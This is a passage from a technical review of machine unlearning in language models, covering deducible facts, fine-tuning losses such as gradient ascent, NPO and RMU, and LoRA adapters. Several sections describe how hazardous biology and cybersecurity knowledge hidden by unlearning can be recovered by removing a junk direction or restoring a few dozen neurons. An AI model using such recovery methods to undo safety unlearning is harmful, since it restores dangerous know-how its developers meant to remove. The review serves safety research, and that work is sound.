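Suppose a method removes the sibling fact, Ron's father, Ginny's mother and, by accident, one birth year. It has removed three of the four facts in the minimal set that includes the marriage, and no other minimal set gives a recall above two thirds, so its recall is 0.75. Six facts lie outside that set and the model retains five of them, so the method's accuracy is 0.83. A method that removed only the sibling fact would have perfect accuracy and a recall of one third.

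The target fact can still be deduced unless recall is exactly 1. At a recall of 0.75, for example, anyone can still deduce that Ron and Ginny are siblings. A score below 1 shows how much of the necessary removal a method has done, but it doesn't mean that the fact is partly protected.

### Removing one relationship from an invented family

To test real methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They fine-tuned four models on these facts: GPT-2 XL and Phi-1.5, which have about 1.5 billion weights each, and Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Finding the best minimal set can be intractable, so they estimated recall with a randomised search, which found 6 to 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts.

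The study tested four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target text less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task vector method overfits a copy of the model to the target text, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter also uses an overfitted copy, but only to adjust next-token probabilities.

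Each method has a setting that makes it remove more of the target fact but also damage more of the model's other knowledge. With this setting high enough for a recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent kept 62 to 77% of the other facts, depending on the model. NPO kept 41 to 74%, task vectors 56 to 64%, and Who's Harry Potter at most 21%. Even the best method therefore lost more than a fifth of the other facts to remove a single relationship, and a recall of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the relationship could no longer be deduced.

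Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage to other knowledge. Removing it deeply, so that it can't be deduced from the facts that remain, is harder partly because a minimal set of facts to remove can contain more than ten. The damage fell mostly on related knowledge. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

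### Inferences that are likely but not certain

Family trees suit this approach because their rules have few exceptions. Most real-world inferences are less certain. Someone who chairs a company's executive meetings and signs its contracts is probably its chief executive, but no rule guarantees it.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the rules with a judge. They picked 200 facts that a model knew from a large knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about other facts that could link the target's subject to its object in up to three steps. OpenAI's o4-mini then read the facts that the model still affirmed, along with its confidence in each, and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the target. If G is this set of facts, e the target and f the judge's rating, unlearning succeeds when

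f(G, e) ≤ γ

for some chosen limit γ.

Testing only the target fact made unlearning look more effective than it was. In more than half of the settings, the measured effect shrank by over 30% once the judge could use related facts. After unlearning, one model gave uncertain answers about whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Its answers still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, as what it is known for, and named that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two, which make it likely but don't prove it. A judge can catch leaks that strict rules would miss, but whether a fact is gone then becomes a matter of degree.

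### Cutting the supporting paths

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar ideas to choose what to remove. Its method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), only selects the forget set. A developer then applies gradient ascent, NPO or another unlearning method to that set.

DUMIC first searches for paths from the target's subject, Ron, to its object, Ginny. It asks the model for facts about Ron and collects the names in the reply. Because the model won't mention everything it associates with Ron, DUMIC also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal vectors into words, to find names present in the middle layers but absent from the reply. It then asks the model how each name relates to Ron and continues from every confirmed link until it reaches Ginny or a limit on path length.

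Many of these paths are useless. For example, Ron's best friend is Harry, and Harry marries Ginny, but these facts don't imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings. DUMIC therefore uses a language model as a judge to discard paths whose facts don't jointly support the target. It also uses multiple-choice questions with an "Unknown" option to drop facts that don't seem to be stored in the model being tested. That model's confidence u(t) in fact t is the probability it gives to the right answer, corrected to better match its actual accuracy.

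A deduction needs every fact on its path, so Wang and colleagues treat a path P as only as strong as its weakest fact:

C(P) = min u(t) over all facts t in P

Their criterion for deep unlearning is that neither the confidence in the target nor C(P) for any supporting path exceeds a threshold. This is stricter than it may seem, because C(P), the minimum confidence among the facts on a path, tends to overstate the path's strength. The probability that all the facts are right is usually lower than the probability that the least certain one is.

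Weakening one fact on each path is enough to meet the criterion. To choose these facts, the last step weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and uses a minimum-cut algorithm to find the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for each of Ron's parents, 0.7 for each of Ginny's and 0.9 for the marriage. The total weight is 1.8 for Ron's parents, 1.4 for Ginny's, and 2.5 for one parent of each plus the marriage. DUMIC would therefore remove the facts about Ginny's parents along with the sibling fact. Confidence is a crude measure of how much a removal matters, since a fact with low confidence may still be important to the model's users.

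### What the cut gains and costs

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They built a reference graph of 4,122 relations from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model, they targeted the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus the minimum cut, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search found.

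Their effectiveness score for a path is 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, the score is the proportion by which C(P) has fallen. They average these scores over all supporting paths in the reference graph. The table shows averages over five fine-tuning methods that could change all the weights. Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 0.90 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma.

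| Model | Forget set | Number of facts | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.92 | 79% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 67% | 0.88 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.41 | 92% | 0.76 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.63 | 90% | 0.70 |
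| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.80 | 39% | 0.29 |

Removing only the minimum cut clearly works better than removing every supporting fact. In Gemma, using gradient ascent and NPO on the full set of supporting facts left no nearby answers unchanged and reduced the reasoning score to zero, which means they had wrecked the model. With the cut, about 90% of nearby answers stayed the same and the reasoning score was around 0.70.

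Part of the cut's advantage over removing the targets alone comes from training on more than twice as many examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, average effectiveness rose from 0.76 to 0.84, so slightly more than half of the cut's gain on Qwen seems to come from the extra training. With sets of equal size, choosing supporting facts added about 0.07 to effectiveness and changed an additional 7% of nearby answers.

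Removing only the targets also weakened many supporting paths. This must be a side effect, because the score excludes the targets' own paths of direct recall. Targets with many supporting paths probably come from the same few families, and one target may well be a supporting fact for another.

An average over paths can also obscure a failure, since one intact path is enough to deduce the removed fact. The reference graph contained about 32 supporting paths per target for Qwen, so a score of 0.92 could leave two or three of them intact for every target.

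The method also worked less well on larger requests. On Qwen, average effectiveness fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Among the methods for which Wang and colleagues give figures, gradient ascent declined least, from 0.99 to 0.84, while SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, fell from 1.00 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of the paths to the additional targets. These targets had fewer known paths, so the decline can't be due to their having more paths to break.

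### The results with low-rank adapters

Effectiveness was much lower when Wang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on Qwen instead of changing all the weights. With the targets alone, it averaged −0.20, meaning the model on balance became more confident in the supporting facts. The minimum cut raised the average to 0.35, but results ranged from −0.05 for NPO with added training on a retain set to 0.79 for gradient ascent.

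Low rank may not be the cause. With the cut, the adapters left 89% of nearby answers unchanged, compared with 79% for full fine-tuning, so they may have been trained too weakly. Their learning rate was only twice that of full fine-tuning, and adapters often need a larger increase. Weak training is a less likely explanation for the gradient ascent result. Gradient ascent changed nearby answers about as much as full fine-tuning did and damaged reasoning far more (0.62 against 0.89), but it was still less effective (0.79 against 0.93).

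In earlier results from Wei and colleagues, whether full fine-tuning or adapters scored higher depended on the unlearning method. When they unlearned facts in question form from Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent scored 0.62 with full fine-tuning and 0.10 with adapters, but full fine-tuning left only 26% of nearby answers unchanged. NPO scored 0.59 with adapters and 0.10 with full fine-tuning, and both versions preserved about 95% of nearby answers. A fair test of low rank would vary the rank while holding the amount of damage constant, which neither study did.

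### Missing routes and stronger reasoners

All of these methods protect only against the inferences that someone thought to include. Wu and colleagues' rules cover only family relationships. DUMIC found 1,376 valid paths in Gemma, whereas a search of the reference graph found 2,794. The reference graph also has gaps, since it contains only what language models extracted from the novels. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro both in the search and to build the evaluation, so an inference it missed could be absent from both.

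A model can also deduce a removed fact by elimination, without a chain of facts. If it knows that one of Hermione, Luna and Ginny is Ron's sister, and can rule out Hermione and Luna, it can deduce that Ginny is his sister without using any fact about her parents. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six logical forms, including chains, elimination and reasoning backwards from a consequence that turned out false, and measured how much of the model's original accuracy each unlearning method removed. On Llama 3.1 8B, task vectors removed 64% of the original accuracy for chains, 35% for elimination and 28% for backward reasoning.

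Other methods showed nearly the opposite pattern. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words cut accuracy on elimination questions by 71%, but raised accuracy on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case by 55%. An increase that large suggests some of these differences come from how a method changes the model's response to a type of question, rather than from which knowledge survived. Still, benchmarks such as *GONE* (2026), which tests chains of two and three facts, can't show whether a removed fact can also be deduced by elimination.

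The judge can also miss deductions. Wei and colleagues compared o4-mini with three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation between their ratings. The model sometimes missed inferences that took several steps, and the students sometimes missed paths when the graph contained 50 to 100 facts. Each found paths that the other had overlooked, so a better reasoner might still infer a fact that neither could.

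This problem will probably get worse over time. Publishing a model's weights fixes the knowledge they contain, but anyone can later give the model's answers to a stronger model, which could also use facts from elsewhere. The judges in these studies had to rely on the facts they were given. Researchers who report that a target is not deducible should therefore specify the reasoner and the information it had.

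### Is a deducible fact stored?

*Breaking Chains* (2024) acknowledges that people may disagree about how many steps of inference unlearning should cover, and whether it should cover some multi-step knowledge at all. The question is difficult partly because a fact can follow from what a model knows even if the model can't deduce it by itself.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) studied models that could say who someone's closest friend was and, when asked separately, when that friend was born. Even when the models answered 97% of these single-fact questions correctly, they often failed when asked directly for the birth date of the person's closest friend, without writing out the steps. Practice at combining facts during pretraining helped with new questions about the people it covered, but not about anyone else. Such a model stores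 the two supporting facts in its weights, but there is little reason to think it also stores the combined fact.

It would also be odd to say that a model has stored every fact it can infer. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model retrained from scratch without one person's records. When a user gives it that person's address and demographic details, it correctly infers something about their health from what it learned about similar people. To prevent inferences of this kind, a developer might have to remove far more than the target itself. The paper gives the example of an image model that must not produce Spider-Man, which could mean removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form.

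A fact that the model can deduce from those that remain seems better described as available but not stored. If the fact could help someone build a weapon, availability is what matters, because the harm is the same whether the model recalled a step or worked it out. But Bogen and colleagues suggest that the law may not require suppressing related outputs when the request is to delete one person's record.

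If a model names Ginny as Ron's sister after that fact is removed, but only after writing out who their parents are, it may have deduced the answer. If it names her immediately, the original association is more likely to have survived, because models are bad at combining facts without intermediate steps. An immediate answer is weaker evidence for famous families like the Weasleys. Text about them often combines such facts, and Karmim and colleagues found that models can learn to make these connections for people they have seen in that kind of text.

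## What unlearning by fine-tuning changes inside the network

In unlearning by fine-tuning, an optimiser determines which weights change, whereas an editor like ROME calculates a change to one chosen matrix. The developer writes a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the developer wants, and gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce it fastest. The main methods differ mostly in their losses.

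### What each loss rewards

Let p(y|x) be the probability the model gives to text y after prompt x, and p₀(y|x) the probability the original model gave it. Ordinary training minimises −log p(y|x), which is small when the text is likely. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set F, so it minimises

L_GA = average over F of log p(y|x)

This trains the model only to give the forget text a lower probability. In the earlier three-word vocabulary, "radium", "polonium" and "America" had scores of 5, 4 and 0 and probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Suppose the forget set contains "Marie Curie discovered polonium". The derivative of log p("polonium") is 1 − p("polonium") with respect to polonium's own score, and minus the probability of the other word with respect to each other word's score. If the optimiser could change the scores directly, one step of size 1 would lower polonium's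 score by 0.73, raise radium's by 0.73 and raise America's by 0.005. Polonium's probability would fall to 8% and radium's would rise to 92%. The loss would improve only because probability had moved to radium, the other element Curie discovered.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The downward push on polonium's score gets stronger as its probability approaches zero. This is a large part of why gradient ascent so easily damages a model badly.

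Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set R, with a number λ to set the balance:

L_GD = L_GA − λ × average over R of log p(y|x)

The second term protects what R covers and whatever happens to depend on the same weights.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with the runaway push instead. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + r^β), where r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

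This can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods take the same step. If β is 0.1 and each token of a 20-token answer has become a third as likely as before, then r^β is (1/3)², or 1/9, and the weight has dropped to 0.2. NPO's updates therefore weaken as the answer becomes less likely. Its loss still rewards only making the answer less likely, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

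Developers can also train the model to say that it doesn't know:

L_IDK = −average over F of log p("I don't know"|x)

Researchers usually add a retain term when they train a model to reply "I don't know", too. The refusal loss does not include the true answer. Once the model reliably refuses, the gradient is close to zero, whatever information about polonium the middle layers contain. A variant trains the model to prefer the refusal to the true answer, which also directly lowers the true answer's probability.

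RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets an internal state. Let h(x) be the residual stream at a chosen layer and h₀(x) the same vector in the original model. RMU minimises

L_RMU = average over F of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that the developer draws once before training, c is a large number, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The loss pushes the model's internal state toward a long, meaningless vector on hazardous text and penalizes changes to that state on other text.

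### Why deletion earns no reward of its own

All five losses are computed only from the model's outputs on the texts in F and R or, for RMU, from its states at one layer on those texts. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs or states get the same loss, even if one of them still stores the fact. Fine-tuning can delete the fact, but only as a side effect of lowering the loss.

It helps to look at single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how a neuron in an MLP layer works: it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. The output of the whole layer is then

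m(x) = a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + …

where aᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i and vᵢ is its fixed vector, a column of the layer's second matrix. If the layer is a memory, the vectors are its contents and the activities decide what the model fetches.

Training can keep "polonium" out of the answer by changing the vectors that point towards it, by making the neurons that write those vectors less active, or by making other neurons cancel or outweigh them. Suppose some early neurons together add 4 units towards polonium, and a late neuron with an activity of 1 subtracts 1 unit, for a total of 3. Raising the late neuron's activity to 5 brings the total to −1 without changing the early neurons. This solution would satisfy any loss computed only from the output.

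The retain term can even penalise deletion. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" for prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. If the forget set covers hacking and the retain set includes some Bible study, erasing that neuron's vector would lower the forget term of the loss but raise the retain term. A change that acts only on text about hacking avoids this conflict.

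None of this proves that fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge in place. Gradients reach every trainable layer, including the ones that store the fact, so the only way to find out which weight changes stop the model from stating the fact is to examine the internals of unlearned models.

### RMU drowns out the answer

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), an informal note on a few days' work, compares the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr with a public version that RMU had trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous prompts, the two models' internal states diverged sharply at layer 8, where the training loss was applied, and the RMU model's activation vectors became much longer. The RMU model replied with blank lines or broken phrases. This suggests that the model responds to hazardous subjects by adding large, meaningless vectors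 to the residual stream.

A long junk vector is disruptive because transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. If the useful content has length 10 and the junk has length 100, rescaling leaves the useful content at about a tenth of its normal strength. The later layers may be intact but receive very little useful signal.

So far this is only a correlation between longer vectors and worse answers. To test whether the junk was the cause, Arditi and Chughtai estimated its direction separately for each subject and stopped the model from writing along it. The model became coherent again. They then measured its score on WMDP. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes this benchmark as 3,668 four-choice questions, together with forget and retain texts for biology and cybersecurity. Removing the junk recovered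 about 71% of the score lost to RMU in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

This is good causal evidence, and in one respect it is better than the evidence from masks and prefixes that bring back edited facts. Researchers trained the masks and prefixes on correct answers, so the training could have supplied some of the answers they recovered. Removing a direction from the residual stream can't add any knowledge of biology, so the recovered answers must have come from the model's own weights.

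The loss that remains after removing the junk is harder to interpret. When the researchers asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one and the RMU model produced blank lines. With the junk removed, the RMU model replied in good English that no such mutation was known. Arditi and Chughtai call this remaining loss deep unlearning and suggest a plausible cause. RMU's code changes only the second matrix of the MLP layers it trains, so neurons still respond to hazardous text, but their output vectors now point towards the junk and their original contribution is gone. Preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

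The missing 29% in biology and 55% in cybersecurity are probably upper limits on what RMU erased, because an imperfect estimate of the junk direction or damage from the intervention itself would also leave a gap.

### Fetching versus storing

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied unlearning methods that train on the model's outputs. They restored components of the original model to the unlearned models one at a time to see which brought the knowledge back. Restoring the neurons' fixed vectors did little, while restoring the activations of MLP neurons in the last layers had the largest effect. Fine-tuning had changed how the models retrieve knowledge but left the fixed vectors mostly intact.

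Copying activations from a model that knows the answer may also copy some of the answer, so recovering it this way doesn't prove that the unlearned model still had it. The failure to recover anything by restoring the vectors is stronger evidence, because it means damage to the vectors can't be the only thing blocking the answer. Such damage could still be one of two obstacles, but this seems unlikely because the vectors had changed so little.

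Hong and colleagues also found that the models behaved differently on unrelated material after unlearning. That makes sense if unlearning changed the last layers, because every answer passes through them.

Unlearning by fine-tuning usually leaves the vectors intact, but RMU rewrites them. It does so in only a few layers, and its changes mostly add interference, so an altered vector doesn't guarantee that the knowledge has been erased.

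### Twenty-three models that had forgotten hacking

Both of these studies covered only a few models or methods. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined public models trained with various methods to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The detailed figures come from a report on the research by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

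WMDP-cyber has 1,987 questions, and the usual test checks which of four lettered options the model picks. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

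These results are consistent with each other. A model that always picks "A" scores about 25% whatever knowledge it contains. If unlearning makes all four answers a thousand times less likely, their order stays the same. Training doesn't specifically target that order, because the methods use cybersecurity text rather than the test's right and wrong answers.

The count of 14 is an imperfect measure of memory, however. Even a model never trained on the subject would probably rank some correct answers first because they sound more plausible than the alternatives, so a fair baseline may be well above 25%.

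Shone and Dunlap trace the low scores to two mechanisms. In one, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off, and link it to the unlearning that generalises best. 新智元 reports that the methods that look most successful on the usual test work this way. The junk that RMU produces in Zephyr closely fits the description.

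The outlet's report also gives results for two methods that seem to belong here, K-FADE and CUT. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning with these methods had shifted the models' internal states in one common direction. The unlearned models ranked the correct answer first on 32 to 47% of questions, and on 72 to 84% after the researchers removed only that shift. As with RMU, a subtraction brought the answers back, which is causal evidence that the models still contained them.

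It also suggests that 14 is an undercount. If the percentages refer to the same questions, these models ranked the right answer first less than half the time and would be among the nine that seemed to have forgotten, even though most of their answers were still there.

The other mechanism suppresses the answer near the output, after it seems to have formed partway through the layers. 新智元 lists four methods that work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, and TAR, which trains a model to resist simulated attempts at retraining it. A group of neurons that used to be active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to several hundred times under TAR. This looks very much like the invented late neuron that cancels polonium, and it agrees with Hong and colleagues' findings about the last layers. Changing late neurons is an easy way for training to suppress an answer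 because few layers remain that could undo the effect.

The rise in activity and the appearance of the answer in the middle layers are correlational evidence. To test for a causal effect, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning in several of the unlearned models, and some of the correct answers ranked first again. This shows that the neurons were suppressing those answers in those models, but not that every answer in every model could be recovered this way.

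Shone and Dunlap's other experiments make it unlikely that the few dozen neurons carried the answers over from the original model. 新智元 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts Shone and Dunlap tested in ordinary models, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. It is hard to fit even one fact that depends on so many neurons into a few dozen, and harder to fit several. Shone and Dunlap add that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so one can interpret what they contribute even though the fact is spread out.

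Those experiments also suggest what a real loss of knowledge looks like. After the researchers interfered with the neurons that help recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of giving no answer or producing gibberish. The link was lost, and Borges was the best answer that the model's remaining knowledge supported. A retain model without that link might well guess in the same way, whereas the blank lines from RMU are a sign of interference.

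Shone and Dunlap also report that fine-tuning in general tends to reuse neurons for the roles they had after pretraining. Increasing an existing neuron's activation is a smaller change than rewriting the dozens or hundreds of neurons that carry a fact, and fine-tuning seems to make the smaller change first.

### Networks small enough to read

Even a good intervention on a large language model shows only part of what the weights store. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by using two-layer networks whose contents they could read directly from the weights.

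Each network takes a list of true-or-false inputs and determines whether they satisfy any of several clauses. One clause might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true, and another inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9. Each clause represents a fact. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of a particular clause and push the output towards "yes" when they detect it. Others counteract false positives from inputs that don't complete any clause. The weights on a clause's inputs show whether the network still encodes it.

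Kodama and colleagues removed a clause using three methods: gradient ascent; the task vector method, which subtracts the weight change that comes from extra training on the target clause; and distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the original using only data without the target clause. They tuned each method so that the network never recognised the target clause but recognised the others as well as possible. They then trained the networks for up to 60 more passes through the data and counted a clause as recovered once the network recognised 80% of its cases.

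| Method | Distance from original weights (yes-neurons / no-neurons) | Passes to recover, training on the target clause | Passes to recover, training on other clauses only | Networks that didn't recover from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 / 0.002 | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004 / 0.017 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 1.013 / 0.989 | 17 | none | 100% |

The distance is 0 if the weights for a clause point in the same direction as before and 1 if they are at right angles. Gradient ascent removed the clause from the networks' behaviour but, by this measure, left its encoding almost unchanged. In nearly half of those networks, the clause came back during training on data that never contained it.

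However, the distance doesn't measure the size of the weights, so it would still be 0 if every weight for the clause had shrunk to a tenth. A high distance doesn't prove erasure either, because a student network learns its own arrangement of neurons and may encode even the clauses it knows in different places. No student recovered the clause from the other clauses, which is better evidence that distillation removed it. Nor did any student recover it within 60 passes over the full original data, which included the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student's new encoding has little room for another clause.

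They also tested whether further training on unrelated data brings a clause back by reversing the erasure or by changing the weights at random until a lightly hidden clause reappears. For each neuron and clause, they measured what share of the later weight change lay along the line of the original erasure. The average was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every condition they report for task vectors, and gradient ascent gave similar results. Random changes would average about 0.42 for a clause with four inputs, so they are right to reject random drift.

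Their preferred explanation, that training on other clauses pulls the network back towards its old encoding, has weaker support. The share they measured is the same whether the weights move back along the line or further away. The inputs of one clause also play interchangeable roles, so erasure and almost any other training will tend to push their weights up or down together, which alone could produce a share close to 1. The clause did return, so at least some of the movement was probably backwards, but the measurement doesn't show what caused it.

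These networks have no late layers that could cancel an answer computed in earlier layers. Gradient ascent still hid the clause, by shifting the weights just enough to make the final output "no".

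## Removing knowledge with low-rank adapters

Developers often remove knowledge from a model by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to a weight matrix, instead of the matrix itself. They can train the adapter with any of the fine-tuning losses. Because an adapter can change a matrix in only a few directions, it seems especially likely to hide knowledge without erasing it.

With an adapter, the model replaces an original weight matrix W₀ with

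W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ stays frozen, while A and B are trained. A has r rows and B has r columns, so BA has rank at most r. The constant α sets the adapter's strength. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Training fewer weights mainly saves memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each weight it trains. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) used adapters to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter books. The method needed 19 GB of GPU memory, compared with 40 to 79 GB for seven other methods, but it took 112 minutes, compared with 22 to 96 minutes for the others.

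### Separate and merged adapters

A developer can store the adapter in its own file and apply it whenever the model runs. W₀ doesn't change, so switching the adapter off restores the removed knowledge. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as a benefit because it makes rolling back a change or handling later requests easier. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also recommend the adapters in *LUNE* partly because the original model remains available.

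Keeping the adapter separate from the original weights W₀ is useful for a company that runs the model on its own servers and may want to correct a mistake. But like a WISE edit, it does not remove the knowledge, because the original weights are kept. Anyone who has the files can discard the adapter, and a company with a legal duty to delete someone's data would still hold that data in W₀.

The alternative is to merge the adapter, which means adding (α/r)BA to W₀ once and keeping only the sum. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) does this before rounding the weights to lower precision. Nobody can switch off a merged adapter without a copy of W₀. Anyone can download W₀ if it is a public model like Llama, but the same is true after full fine-tuning. A merged adapter therefore differs from full fine-tuning only in the limited rank of its changes, and the question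 of how rank affects how deeply the knowledge is removed applies only to merged adapters.

### The argument from the null space

For an input vector x, the matrix with its adapter gives

Wx = W₀x + (α/r)B(Ax)

Ax is a list of r numbers. If they are all zero, the adapter adds nothing to the matrix's output for x. The inputs for which this happens form the null space of A, which has at least d − r dimensions, where d is the length of x. With r = 16 and d = 4,096, the null space has at least 4,080 dimensions. For any other input, the adapter adds a mixture of the r columns of B.

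An adapter's low rank looks like a serious obstacle to removing a whole subject. Suppose a matrix stores 1,000 facts about hacking under 1,000 independent keys. Giving each key its own new value could take a change of rank 1,000, like a large batch of MEMIT edits. A rank-16 adapter can't make that change, but it can easily detect that a text is about hacking and add a vector that disrupts the later layers, which would leave the facts stored in the model.

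However, a model's real inputs don't spread evenly over the dimensions that this argument counts. A random vector with 4,096 entries would on average have only 0.4% of its squared length in the 16 dimensions that the adapter responds to. But training adjusts A to respond to the forget texts, and the vectors from those texts tend to vary mostly along a few directions, so few of these vectors are likely to fall in the null space of A.

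Deleting values can also require a much lower rank than replacing them. In the earlier example with three names, ROME's edit left radium under Curie's birth name. A different rank-one change to the original matrix removes it from both of her names:

[[1,0,1],[0,1,0]] + [[−1,0,−1],[0,0,0]] = [[0,0,0],[0,1,0]]

Now neither of Curie's names retrieves anything, and Ramsay's still retrieves krypton. ROME's edit missed the birth name because it was based on one key, not because it had rank one.

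More generally, if v is a vector of length 1, subtracting v(vᵀW₀) from W₀ stops the matrix from writing anything along v. This change has rank one however many keys led to v. Its null space contains exactly the inputs for which W₀ wrote nothing along v, so leaving their outputs unchanged does no harm. However, the layer can no longer use v for other knowledge, such as the fact that old watch dials glowed because of radium. Whether a low-rank change can delete a subject depends on how many directions the subject's values occupy and how much other knowledge shares them.

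The argument also considers one matrix at a time, whereas adapters usually change many. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put them on seven matrices in every layer, which makes 224 adapters in Llama 2 7B. If two matrices W₁ and W₂ act one after the other with changes D₁ and D₂, their combined change is

(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂D₁ + D₂(W₁ + D₁)

Each term on the right has rank at most r, but their sum can have rank up to 2r. A nonlinear function between the matrices removes this limit, because a small shift can switch different neurons on or off for different inputs. Earlier changes may also move an input out of a later adapter's null space.

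The null-space argument sets a firm limit on what an adapter can do to one matrix, but it doesn't show that knowledge must survive in the model, so that has to be tested.

### Erasure with adapters of rank 4

The most detailed case for adapters comes from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), uses the model's own predictions to define what it should say without the knowledge. It compares the probabilities for a text after two openings, one presenting the writer as an expert on bioweapons and the other as a novice. The target probability for each next token x is

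P_target(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose the next token is either a technical term or "maybe". The original model gives them 60% and 40%, the expert opening changes this to 80% and 20%, and the novice opening to 40% and 60%. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "maybe" gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Dividing by their sum gives 20% and 80%. Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, and at that strength the formula puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio.

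They trained rank-4 adapters on layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr 7B to match these targets on hazardous text. Training also used a retain term for other text and, in smaller models, a term for fluency. They judged the result by four criteria. Innocence means the model lacks the target knowledge, specificity means it keeps its other abilities, and seamlessness means it still writes fluently when asked about the erased subject. Robustness means adversarial prompts can't bring the knowledge back. The table shows the main results for the first three, with RMU for comparison.

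| Criterion | Test | Original | ELM | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | WMDP biology (guessing gives 25%) | 64.4% | 29.7% | 30.5% |
| Innocence | WMDP cybersecurity | 44.3% | 27.2% | 27.3% |
| Specificity | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 58.5% | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| Seamlessness | Perplexity of its answers under another model (lower is more fluent) | 6.0 | 10.9 | 24.8 |

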